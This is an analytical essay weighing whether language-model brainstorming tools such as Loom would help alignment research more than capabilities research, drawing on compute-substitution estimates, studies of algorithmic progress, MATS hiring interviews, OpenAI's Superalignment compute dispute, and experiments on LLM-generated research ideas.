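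The two models give different results because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Over the decade, computation became much cheaper, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because AI models grew faster than the price of computation fell. Laboratories meanwhile increased their spending on compute relative to wages. If they need compute in general, they were buying more of a good substitute for labor as it became cheaper. If they need large experiments, they were spending more on them despite the rising price because labor couldn't replace them.

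A small increase in labour loses most of its effect only if the elasticity is near zero. If the experiment-based estimate is right, modest help with research labour would therefore do almost nothing for frontier laboratories unless they could also run more large experiments. But the estimate is very imprecise. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data, the standard error is 0.42, so the estimate is only about one and a half standard errors below 0.5, an elasticity at which a little more labour still helps.

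The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They acknowledge that in the experiment-based model this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The fixed ratio also puts the same series on both sides of the equation, because research compute is always a third of training compute. This makes a close fit easier to get, so the model's R² of 0.98 is not much reason to trust it.

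The headcounts are also crude, because they include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu got similar results in all their robustness checks, but the checks used the same four companies and much of the same guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally good, so neither estimate measures the effect of better ideas.

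Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the experiment-based model. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. This only shows that something is wrong with the raw-compute model, though. If both models are wrong, the extra variable could have made the estimate worse.

Before this attempt, the debate relied on figures from other industries. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, so that each is of limited use without the other, software alone can speed up progress only until compute runs short. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. It thought a similar value would stop a runaway improvement in software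 before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought calculated that, at that elasticity, unlimited labour could make progress at most about six times as fast as today.

Forethought replied that a ceiling of six is implausibly low. It argues that a laboratory with unlimited expert labour could run smaller experiments, stop failing runs early, optimise every layer of its software and think of much better algorithms. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such options. Forethought also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find more substitution than estimates over a year or so, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around the more plentiful input. It thinks the most likely elasticity for AI research is between 0.83 and 1.

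Forethought also replies to the claim that only large experiments count. It says that over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did.

Forethought's reply is a good objection if measured progress in algorithms came from a steady supply of new ideas. But it is weaker if much of that progress came from using a few existing ideas at ever larger scale, because progress could then have continued even while fewer large experiments were possible.

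### Where algorithmic progress came from

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. One influential estimate puts the gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They built a small modern model, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score.

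Most improvements were small. Changes to the optimiser, which adjusts a model as it learns, and to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, each saved less than a factor of two. Different schedules for the learning rate made almost no difference. The improvements also overlapped. Their separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7 over an older type of network, but the model that combined them all gained only a factor of 7.9.

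Most of the remaining progress came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, to transformers. The other was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The old rule recommended too little data, and its replacement is known as Chinchilla, after a DeepMind model. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer under the old rule and 3.7 to the correction, out of a total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could explain.

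Such a large gain from one idea is a problem for the four-step argument. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it takes a little over four years to grow by a factor of 352. An early objection to premise 1 was that a single new design could advance the field as much as years of adding processors, and these figures suggest that the transformer did roughly that.

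But the transformer was worth so much only with a lot of compute. By Epoch AI's reading of the same experiments, its advantage was 6.3-fold in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A researcher with little compute would have seen a good improvement, but not how much it would grow. The data rule was even harder to get right with little compute. At the model sizes its inventors tested, the old rule was about as good as the new one. Its faults appeared only in larger models, and later researchers traced them partly to the small size of the original experiments.

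An ideal brainstorming tool could have suggested both changes, but the second would have looked almost worthless to anyone who tested it on a small model. So even a field that depends on a few great ideas can be limited by compute, if it takes large experiments to tell which ideas are great.

The same results weaken Forethought's point about the past decade. If the gain from the transformer keeps growing with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year because laboratories train larger models, even if nobody invents anything. Continued progress while large experiments became rarer would then be weak evidence that research doesn't need them.

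Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale on very small transformers, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used in the experiments. The trend might change over that range. The study also leaves out most improvements in training data and in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

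Epoch AI suspects that better data explains a large part of the progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and partly synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data. In the year before Epoch AI's post, models also improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Work on data doesn't fit well into any of the categories in the four-step argument, because it takes some ideas and some compute but also a lot of patient labour. Many of CSET's respondents in 2022 had already named data as what they lacked.

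### Insight or engineering?

Even if compute is the main limit, how well a laboratory uses it depends on some kind of labour. A brainstorming tool helps only if that labour consists largely of coming up with ideas and choosing among them. Two forum users argued about this when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models available.

One of them thought that AI would not speed up AI research very much soon. The sceptic cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95 per cent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. On this view, picking the right trick and applying it to a large model matters most. A wrong choice can waste a training run costing millions of dollars, and small experiments are a poor guide because some tricks stop working at scale and others work only at scale. The sceptic added that if engineers' time were the real limit,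 rich companies would already have hired enough engineers to remove it.

The other participant replied that engineering makes up most of the labour. People with relevant experience had mostly told this participant that research taste is somewhat important but fairly common, and that fast execution matters at least as much. AI companies seem about as keen to hire good engineers as research scientists. Hiring more engineers doesn't substitute for having faster ones, because some of the work is serial. Engineers can also reduce how much compute experiments need, so some of their work eases the compute limit.

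The sceptic then divided the labour into four parts: routine software engineering, harder systems design, new ideas for improving models, and senior researchers' decisions about which ideas to give large amounts of compute. Faster work on the first three would help only by getting results to the senior researchers sooner or by giving them better ideas to choose from. The sceptic guessed that this might double the labour's productivity but would not multiply it by ten.

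Another commenter objected to the claim about scale, pointing to studies that run old algorithms on modern amounts of compute and new algorithms on old amounts. Newer methods seem to do better at both sizes. The sceptic partly agreed, but replied that a trick may help a little in a small model and a great deal in a large one, which makes it hard to tell from small tests which tricks are best. Later results from Gundlach and colleagues fit this restated claim fairly well. The transformer already did better in small models, but its lead was much smaller there than in large ones. However, most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same gain at every size, so small experiments may be a reasonable guide to ordinary improvements.

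If engineering is most of the labour, human-steered text generation should do little for capabilities research, as Owen's interviews also suggest. If senior researchers' choices are the main limit, the tool could matter more, because it might improve the ideas they choose from. The sceptic doubted that any AI short of human-level ability could do that. If the sceptic is right, the case for the tool helping alignment is also weaker, because the four-step argument needs the model to contribute good ideas there.

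### How far premise 1 holds

At frontier laboratories, premise 1 is probably true as a claim about quantities. Compute takes most of the research budget, its heavy users are the ones who report a shortage, and the largest gains on record could be demonstrated only with large models. Having the same ideas sooner would barely help. Suppose labour's share is 26 per cent, ideas take a tenth of researchers' working time (a guess loosely based on Owen's interviews), and a tool speeds up that part by 20 per cent. Labour then becomes about 1.7 per cent more productive, and research speeds up by about 0.4 per cent.

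The premise is much weaker as a claim about better ideas. If the same tool raised the number of successful experiments by 10 per cent, that gain would be more than twenty times the gain from speed. The surveys, budgets and regressions don't measure whether a tool can do this, but they do show that the laboratories with the most compute would have the most to gain, because each of their experiments is so expensive.

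Buying more processors could also make frontier laboratories less compute-bound over time. Suppose compute and labour are complements with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal shares to begin with. If research compute triples while labour stays the same, another 1 per cent of compute speeds up research by only about 0.25 per cent, while another 1 per cent of labour speeds it up by about 0.75 per cent, because labour is now the scarcer input. This doesn't happen if experiments have to grow as fast as the supply of compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's experiment-based model, because a laboratory with three times the compute runs no more experiments than before. Whether premise 1 will still be true of these companies in a few years therefore depends on how large their experiments have to be to produce useful results.

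For most other machine learning researchers, the survey evidence is against premise 1, though it is four years old and few people replied. Respondents said they lacked people and data more than processors, and Owen's interviews suggest that much of the shortage of people is a shortage of engineering time. More ideas might help some of these researchers, particularly those who choose projects that need only a few processors. Their gains would affect the race between capabilities and alignment mainly when a frontier laboratory took up one of their ideas. The laboratory would then have to test the idea at scale, on processors it also needs for testing other ideas.

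## Is alignment research limited by ideas?

Premise 2 starts from the claim that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic. The idea of a paradigm comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who gave the study of light before Newton as an example of a field without one. Several schools had their own theories of what light was, and each writer had to begin again from the foundations. Many people who do conceptual alignment research think their field is in a similar state. They don't agree on how much they can learn from today's models about more dangerous ones, or on what would count as a solution.

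Alignment research may not be short of ideas, even if someone still has to think of the right framework. Before Newton, the study of light had plenty of theories but no agreed way to choose among them.

One newcomer to alignment wrote online that a conference had left them less sure that the field was limited by ideas. They had arrived believing that it needed more good ideas, and that growth in other activities might achieve little without them. Experienced researchers there advised people to take the abstract ideas they already had, make them concrete and test them, and also said that the field had too few mentors.

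### Are random ideas worth having?

A few weeks after *Cyborgism* appeared, another alignment researcher wrote a forum post about AI tools for his field. He liked such tools in principle, but thought most people who planned to build them didn't know what alignment researchers needed. One of his examples was a program that lets a language model babble ideas at its user, an unflattering description that fits Loom. He thought the field already had plenty of random ideas.

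A commenter disagreed, arguing that the field is pre-paradigmatic, so nobody knows which ideas will turn out best, and that the existing ones are mostly alike and will probably fail. On this view, wildly new ideas are the bottleneck, especially if people can test them directly or discard them quickly after a discussion. But the commenter didn't think this favoured language models. In a brief trial, ChatGPT had answered a request for truly unique business ideas with slightly wacky versions of familiar ones. The commenter thought a crude program that combined words at random might do better.

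The post's author replied that almost all random ideas violate constraints researchers already know about, or do nothing about the known obstacles. He cared more about whether a new colleague understood the problem than whether they had a new approach, and he thought understanding was scarcer. Among people who did understand it, he would prefer someone with their own research programme. The commenter largely conceded, and the author in turn accepted that GPT models failed to produce even new bad ideas.

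The constraints matter so much because their effects multiply. Suppose a good proposal has to satisfy 20 independent constraints, and a random idea has an even chance of satisfying each one. About one idea in a million satisfies them all, so someone who reads 40 ideas a day would need about 72 years, on average, to find one. Another commenter made the same point about a problem with 100 dimensions, where nobody could generate enough random ideas in a million years.

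Human-steered text generation avoids the worst of this because the person doesn't wait for a complete idea before judging it. If she can tell at each fork whether a continuation violates the next constraint, she needs about two tries per constraint, or 40 continuations in all, which she can read in a day. But she has to know the constraints and notice a violation at once, and in conceptual work a proposal can look sound for months before anyone finds the flaw. Loom may therefore be quite useful to people who understand the problem well, but the post's author estimated that the number of people with more than a couple of years' experience of the hard central problems was in the low dozens at most.

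A commenter in the same discussion made a more modest case for babble, that it could help even if the model's ideas weren't good. People tend to keep thinking in the direction they have already taken, and a random but on-topic continuation can prompt them to think in a new one. A colleague could do this too, but it would take up their time. The commenter hadn't tried this and didn't expect a large gain. They also worried that people who took the text too seriously might come to prefer ideas that only sound right.

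The post's author also wrote that coding an experiment takes him hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months. If the coding takes three days and the thinking six weeks, ideas in a broad sense account for 93 per cent of the total time. The machine learning researchers whom Owen interviewed described nearly the opposite, with quick hypotheses and slow implementation. The four-step argument needs the two fields to differ in this way, so the author's account gives it some support, though it is only one person's experience.

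However, most of his work consists of turning a vague notion into the right mathematical definition or measurement, and having more vague notions wouldn't shorten that much. Some of the mathematics may already exist. As one commenter remembered it, the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason about a world too complex to model fully, derived from scratch much mathematics that was already published. A tool that found the existing results would have saved them time without supplying any new ideas.

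Despite his doubts about babble, the post's author thought good tools could plausibly double research productivity, or perhaps raise it five to ten times on the optimistic end, as long as most of the important thinking passes through a human user. He meant productivity on the slowest steps of hard alignment problems, since writing and coding are probably easier to speed up. He would have built tools unlike Loom that put on the page what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the example they picture while working through some mathematics. He expected a gain of five to ten times to be about as hard to achieve as training outstanding scientists reliably and in large numbers.

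Another commenter couldn't think of any product that had tripled the pace of research. They guessed that Google Scholar and mathematical software had sped it up by a factor of 1.3 to 2. They suggested that anyone who claims a factor of three should ask whether they would rather work nine hours a day without the tool or three hours with it. All these numbers are guesses, and nobody in the discussion had measured a tool's effect on alignment research.

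### Work that has to happen in sequence

The researcher who objected that alignment is short of serial labour illustrated the point with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If human-level AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it arrives two years sooner, alignment won't be finished in time, even if whatever sped up AI also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

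In this account, the search for the right concepts is the work that most clearly has to be done in sequence. Technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them can take a later generation that was trained in the old framework but is young enough to look for another. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. Conceptual research therefore determines when the work as a whole is finished, and adding researchers does little to speed it up.

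On the same numbers, idea tools could still help. If a tool cut the 25-year pieces to 24 years, a speed-up of only about 4 per cent, alignment research would finish in time. Whether Loom could do this depends on what takes up the 25 years. If a whole community spends them learning to use a concept and gradually discovering what is wrong with it, a good suggestion does little to shorten them.

The commenter who wanted wilder ideas also said that only a few researchers work on each promising direction, with little "stacking" of several people on the same one. This might be because the work is serial, so that each step has to be finished before someone else can start the next. But it might only mean that the field is small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and suggests that at least 100,000 people may work on machine learning.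 It treats alignment as a machine learning problem that people can solve with real experiments, and calls for a much larger effort. If that is right, adding people to existing directions would help, and recruitment and money could change the lack of stacking.

### Whom safety teams want to hire

A team that lacks ideas should want to hire people who have them. MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, examined hiring needs in a 2024 study. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues report on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and other prominent people in the field. They sort researchers loosely into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who open up new directions, Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and Amplifiers are good at managing people and projects. The table gives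 the order of demand for these types.

| Where | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The safety teams at large companies had a backlog of experiments they wanted to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few promising directions to many speculative new ones. When asked whether their organisation could use someone else with big ideas, one interviewee said there are "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good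 ideas".

In the comments, a co-author of the study recalled that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. By headcount, this is strong evidence against premise 2. But about 60 people would then be working on the ideas of one or two Connectors, so improving those ideas would matter a great deal. Most organisations also said they would make an exception for an experienced Connector with a record of influential ideas. They wanted a few very good ideas and had no use for a large number of average ones.

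A reader of the study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. People with a new direction often found their own organisation, and the study deliberately said little about what new organisations need. yams and colleagues also concentrated on strongly experimental research, because most of the jobs and money were there, and they saw few openings for pure theorists. Their results are therefore much better evidence about empirical alignment research than about conceptual research, where a theory that nobody has thought of wouldn't show up as a job opening.

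MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers held them back. They found research taste the hardest skill to develop. Most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experimental work. According to a follow-up comment from the project, laboratories were already looking for someone closer to a cross between a Connector and an Iterator.

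MATS describes these findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. About 18 months after the first study, Ryan Kidd of MATS went on the podcast Into AI Safety and still named Amplifiers as the easiest gain for anyone trying to build up the field.

### The compute OpenAI promised

Empirical alignment researchers can also run short of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and committed 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that the problem needed breakthroughs, but also that many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments and that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*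 (2023), Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, put the tasks he hoped to automate into two broad groups, one of which looked like traditional machine learning engineering.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20 per cent. They also said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra processors. According to one, the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

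OpenAI's promise was too vague for anyone to say exactly how far short the company fell. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

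Most of these accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with one another and with Leike's public statement. The team had ideas that it didn't have the compute to test, so it was compute-bound in the same sense as capabilities research is in the four-step argument. More ideas would have added to the backlog of untested ones. But the shortage resulted from OpenAI's priorities, since the company had the processors and used them for other work.

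OpenAI has since described a division of labour between laboratories and outside researchers. In February 2026, it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing, and it wanted independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas", among other things. The fund had £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* adds that the fund offers access to compute and mentoring from the institute's scientists. Its organisers evidently expect even unconventional projects to need more than money and time to think.

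### Institutional barriers

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (ICML 2026) criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment research. This version assumes that alignment research is limited by how capable AI systems are, so it will speed up as they become more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity, and that a laboratory without it would gain little from more intelligence.

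The paper is about AI systems doing the research, but its objection also applies to a person with Loom. Some of the larger organisations in the 2025 MATS interviews could have trained more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. MATS also says that nobody outside a frontier laboratory can properly study how to put a safety method into a commercial model, which requires reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions.

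Outsiders may not get much more access soon. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate AI safety. The pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive. Limited access is mainly a problem for empirical research. Someone trying to define what it means for a system to accept correction can work without OpenAI's models, although a laboratory would eventually have to adopt the definition.

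### Conceptual and empirical alignment research

For conceptual research, premise 2 is at least partly right. If the forum post's author is typical, deciding what to try and how to define it takes most of the time, and extra processors or engineers would not speed it up much. But random ideas are easy to produce. The field lacks ideas that respect the known constraints, and people who can recognise such ideas. It also has few reliable tests for ideas, so each additional one gives researchers more to read before it leads to any progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. The evidence that ideas are the main constraint is thin, since it consists mostly of a few researchers' opinions and one account of a working week.

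Premise 2 was probably false for most empirical alignment research in 2023 and 2024. Teams had more ideas for experiments than people to run them, and those at OpenAI also lacked processors. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares a lot of alignment research to ordinary sciences such as biology and physics, and a backlog of experiments is a familiar problem in those sciences too.

AI coding tools have since begun to change this. Suppose an empirical project used to take 100 days, with 10 for choosing the experiment, 50 for engineering and 40 for waiting while models train. If AI makes the engineering five times as fast, the project takes 60 days. Choosing the experiment rises from 10 to 17 per cent of the total time, and waiting rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Halving the time spent choosing would now make the project 9 per cent faster, compared with 5 per cent before. In this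 example, ideas become somewhat more important, but compute becomes the main constraint.

AI systems can also do more than the engineering. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on alignment problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. If they don't, more of the work left for people will be conceptual. The organisations that spoke to MATS in late 2025 similarly predicted a greater need for Connectors, though they were still mostly hiring Iterators. Funding has also moved a little towards conceptual work, and the Alignment Project now funds research in game theory, cryptography and computational complexity.

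This shift doesn't by itself favour alignment over capabilities research. Capabilities researchers use the same coding tools, so choosing good experiments becomes a larger part of their work too. They also have far more processors to run experiments on.

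## Do language models give researchers ideas that hold up?

The four-step argument holds only if human-steered text generation produces worthwhile ideas. janus, who built Loom, began using GPT-3 in summer 2020 and worked with it intensively for about six months. janus describes the results in the appendix to *Cyborgism*. The largest tree of continuations ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300. To work on alignment, janus would place a concept inside a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual and see how the text developed. Sometimes janus had the model imitate alignment researchers criticising an idea, or write comments a draft post might attract.

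janus reports that GPT-3 "has not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, and blames both the weakness of the model and the difficulty of contributing to the field at all. The sessions did yield new framings and some new concepts. It also became a running joke that when janus's collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already produced it days, weeks or months earlier, and janus says this is basically true. If so, the model could sometimes match a human colleague. But an idea that sits in a tree for months until a colleague proposes it hasn't sped up much. Someone still had to see that it was good and work it out.

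janus found the indirect benefits much larger. Hours of daily use taught janus how language models behave, and in 2020 janus was already writing about why it helps to have a model reason in steps, two years before most people recognised this. That discovery came from studying the model, so it doesn't show that the model has good ideas about alignment. It is also the technique that later helped lead to reasoning models, which makes it an awkward example of a benefit to alignment.

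This is one enthusiast's experience with a model that is now very old, and Kees and janus concede that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. janus expected the next generation of models to be significantly more useful. Later experiments involved newer models and far more people, but not Loom.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one project proposal each. For each one, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. All seven topics concerned new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and in a small test experts could then tell human from AI proposals no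 better than chance. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing which were human and which were AI.

On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

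The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. So the AI agent's ideas beat fairly typical human ideas on novelty, which is less impressive than beating ideas that experts would choose to spend a year on.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the sorting 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The overall score was closely related to novelty and excitement but had almost no relation to feasibility, so a proposal could score well even if it would be hard to carry out.

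One part of the study comes close to human-steered generation. Besides the agent's top-ranked ideas, the reviewers saw 49 that the paper's first author had picked from the agent's output. Only 17 of these were also among the agent's own choices. The author's selection scored 5.34 overall, about half a point more than the agent's. However, the statistical tests compared each set only with the human-written ideas, so they don't establish that the author chose better than the agent.

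The selection was also much lighter than in Loom. The agent produced about 200 distinct ideas per topic, about 1,400 in all, and the person kept roughly one in 30. Someone using Loom chooses among five or six continuations every paragraph, so two paragraphs would narrow the options about as much. The person also judged finished proposals, so they couldn't rescue one that had started well and gone wrong halfway.

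### What happened when experts did the work

A year later, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested some of these ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher was randomly given one idea within topics they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 new reviewers judged the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the AI agent.

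The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas, first as proposals and then as finished projects.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

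Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but this is less certain. The human projects were significantly better on everything in the table except novelty when each review counts as a separate observation, but none of the final differences is significant when each project counts once. The second method is more cautious because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

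Chance probably explains part of the fall. The AI ideas in this study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, while AI ideas in the full 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas had scored 4.83, while human ideas averaged 5.10 in the full study. When scores are noisy, a group that starts above or below its usual level tends to move back toward it. Measured from the full averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points for effectiveness and the human ideas about 0.3. The difference in losses shrinks from 1.8 points to a little over 1, which is still large on this scale.

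Si and colleagues checked whether researchers' changes to the ideas had caused the fall in scores. One AI proposal, on having models play roles from different cultures, had excited reviewers because it included ratings by native speakers. That was too expensive, so the researcher had a language model do the rating, and a later reviewer named the lack of human ratings as a weakness. The same thing happened to six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out those six did not change the results. More of the fall seems to come from what reviewers could see. They gave the proposals credit for experiments that might work, and once the experiments had been run, they could check whether they had worked and against which alternatives.

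The scores for proposals were mostly a poor guide to the scores for finished projects, which is the most worrying result for someone choosing among continuations. AI ideas that excited reviewers more as proposals tended to excite them less once carried out, though with 24 ideas this may be due to chance. These reviewers had a complete proposal and about half an hour to study it, while a person using Loom often has little more to go on than whether a continuation seems exciting.

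The experiment provides little evidence about alignment. Safety was one of the seven topics, with two human and four AI ideas. Si and colleagues print two of those four AI ideas in a random set of examples. Both are prompting methods meant to make a model harder to attack or mislead, and they scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, well above the AI average of 3.4. Two projects are too few to conclude much from, and neither resembles conceptual alignment research.

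Taken alone, weak AI ideas about machine learning would support the four-step argument. An earlier calculation found that a modest rise in the success rate of experiments would help a laboratory more than faster brainstorming. If the models' ideas fail when tested, the models mostly can't speed up capabilities research by raising that rate. But alignment research gains more than capabilities research only if the models' ideas about alignment are better, and a test of prompting methods can't show that.

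Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a model from 2024. Si, Yang and colleagues (*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, 2026) had newer models propose improvements to the training of language models, and built a system that tested a large fraction of the ideas automatically. The models often came up with meaningful changes to the algorithms, and could find ideas that held up in experiments. When the system used the results to search for better ideas, though, progress tended to level off early. This is again capabilities research, and no person chose among the ideas as they developed.

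### How many different ideas do the models have?

Reading more continuations helps only if they differ. In the 2024 study, the agent generated 4,000 ideas for each topic. Its prompt listed the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, but the share of new ideas in each batch kept falling until further batches added hardly any. After Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic were left, which one person could read in a week at 40 a day.

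The count depends on how researchers identify duplicates. They usually turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar two embeddings are. Identical embeddings score 1, and those of unrelated texts score close to 0. Si and colleagues dropped any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one, a threshold they chose after reading some of the pairs.

The same kind of measurement suggests that switching models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about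 success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, although one version of their paper calls this just a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

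The original answers still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the sameness is real. We don't know whether people would give more varied answers. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

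This dispute also casts some doubt on the figure of 200 distinct ideas, because an idea worded like one of thousands of earlier ones might still be new. The two studies used different embedding models, so a similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in both, and Si and colleagues partly guarded against this mistake by reading the pairs. Still, 200 is a rough estimate and could well be too low.

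*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares language models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, the researchers found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human judges on a sample.

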